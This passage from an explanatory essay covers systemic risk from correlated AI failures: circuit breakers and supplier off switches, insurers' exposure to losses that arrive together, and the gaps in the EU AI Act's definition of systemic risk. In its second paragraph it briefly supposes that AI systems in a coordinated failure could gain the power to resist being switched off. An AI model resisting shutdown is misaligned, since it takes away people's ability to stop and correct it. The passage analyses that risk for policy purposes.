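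Such breakers would suit cascades best, because even a short interruption gives people time to remove the false information. They need a point that all the traffic has to pass through, and agents that exchange ordinary emails have no such point. The proposal therefore includes a common system of identities and permissions for agents, which does not yet exist across companies. That system would be another shared component that could fail.

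A supplier's off switch can't stop copies that run on private machines, on classified networks or inside drones. In a coordinated failure, the switch would also have to work before the systems had gained the power to resist it. People are more likely to use it early if they have fallbacks, because without them switching the systems off may look worse than waiting.

### Why insurers fear losses that arrive together

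Insurance works well when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. It pays $10 million in an average year, and if the claims are independent, $20 million is enough in more than 99% of years. But if a tenth of the claims come from one cause that hits every customer at once, then about once in a thousand years the insurer owes $1 billion. The average cost is the same, but the insurer would need fifty times as much money to cover such a year.

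Insurers normally spread risks across regions, since a hurricane in Florida does not damage houses in Japan. According to the Insurance Business article *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, this works less well for AI because a flaw in a widely used model can cause losses across countries and industries. A report by Lockton Re and Armilla, two companies in the insurance business, recommends that insurers check how many of their customers depend on the same models, according to Asia Insurance Review.

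*Underwriting the Agent Economy* finds that insurers offering AI cover currently set low limits, in the tens of millions of dollars, and exclude some losses. Some policies do not pay for large outages at a model supplier. A business may therefore be insured against its own isolated mistakes but not against the joint failure that would hurt it most. The exclusions may also be hard to apply, because without detailed records nobody can tell whether a loss came from the base model or from how the customer set it up.

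Many older insurance policies do not mention AI, so insurers could owe money for a joint failure that they never included in their prices. As of March 2026, policies that did not mention AI accounted for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents. Some US insurers have begun to exclude AI from general liability policies. According to Cueto, Reuters found in August that several cyber insurers were mostly clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI.

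Insurance can also prevent losses. In 1894, American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment for fire risk, and building codes later required certified products. AI insurers could charge less to customers who have tested a fallback or use a checker that differs from the system it checks. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives an optimistic account of this approach, but its lead author works for a company that develops a certification standard for AI agents. Price differences will also do little to reduce correlation until someone can measure it.

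Private insurers could not cover the largest losses. The same report estimates that they could absorb a catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions of dollars, though with difficulty, and predicts that governments would pay for losses beyond that. Zurich also thinks that very large losses may need a scheme shared by governments and insurers.

Insurers could make a disaster worse by withdrawing coverage. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, they stopped covering terrorism, which halted large building projects and grounded airlines until governments stepped in. If they stopped covering AI in the same way, companies with sound systems might have to switch them off in the same month. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that a disaster that did about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the US economy several trillion dollars over five years, partly for this reason.

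### Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

The definition of "systemic risk" in the European Union's AI Act covers only part of what joint failure involves. The Act ties systemic risk to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which it presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can designate other models, using criteria such as how many businesses use them. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market and be able to spread from a model to the products built on it.

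The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to test them, assess and reduce those risks, protect the models against attack and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from a year later. By mid-2026, the computing threshold used to help identify these models was already under review, because developers had found ways to make models more capable with less training computation.

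Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, criticise the Act for defining high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, because ordinary models can also spread errors or discrimination widely. The rules would cover a huge model that hardly anyone uses but might miss a small one that many power companies use. They point out that research on banking crises examines how institutions affect each other as well as how strong each one is.

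Hacker and colleagues distinguish four levels at which AI can create systemic risk: one widely used model, several models that fail together, models built into large online platforms, and models built into institutions such as courts and banks. The EU's AI Act deals mainly with the first. They prefer the approach of the Digital Services Act, an earlier EU law that imposes duties on online platforms according to their reach, starting at 45 million monthly users in the EU. A similar rule for AI would cover widely used models of modest ability. It would still miss a hundred small models that all learned the same mistake, unless regulators also tested them together.

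Reporting under the AI Act has a similar gap. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that much of the information about serious incidents will go only to public authorities. Regulators could use it to spot a pattern across companies, but insurers and other users would see none of it unless the authorities published at least a summary.

The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If the strait scenario took place in Europe, regulators could examine the version of M that banks use, but the Act would not cover the copy on the analysts' classified network.
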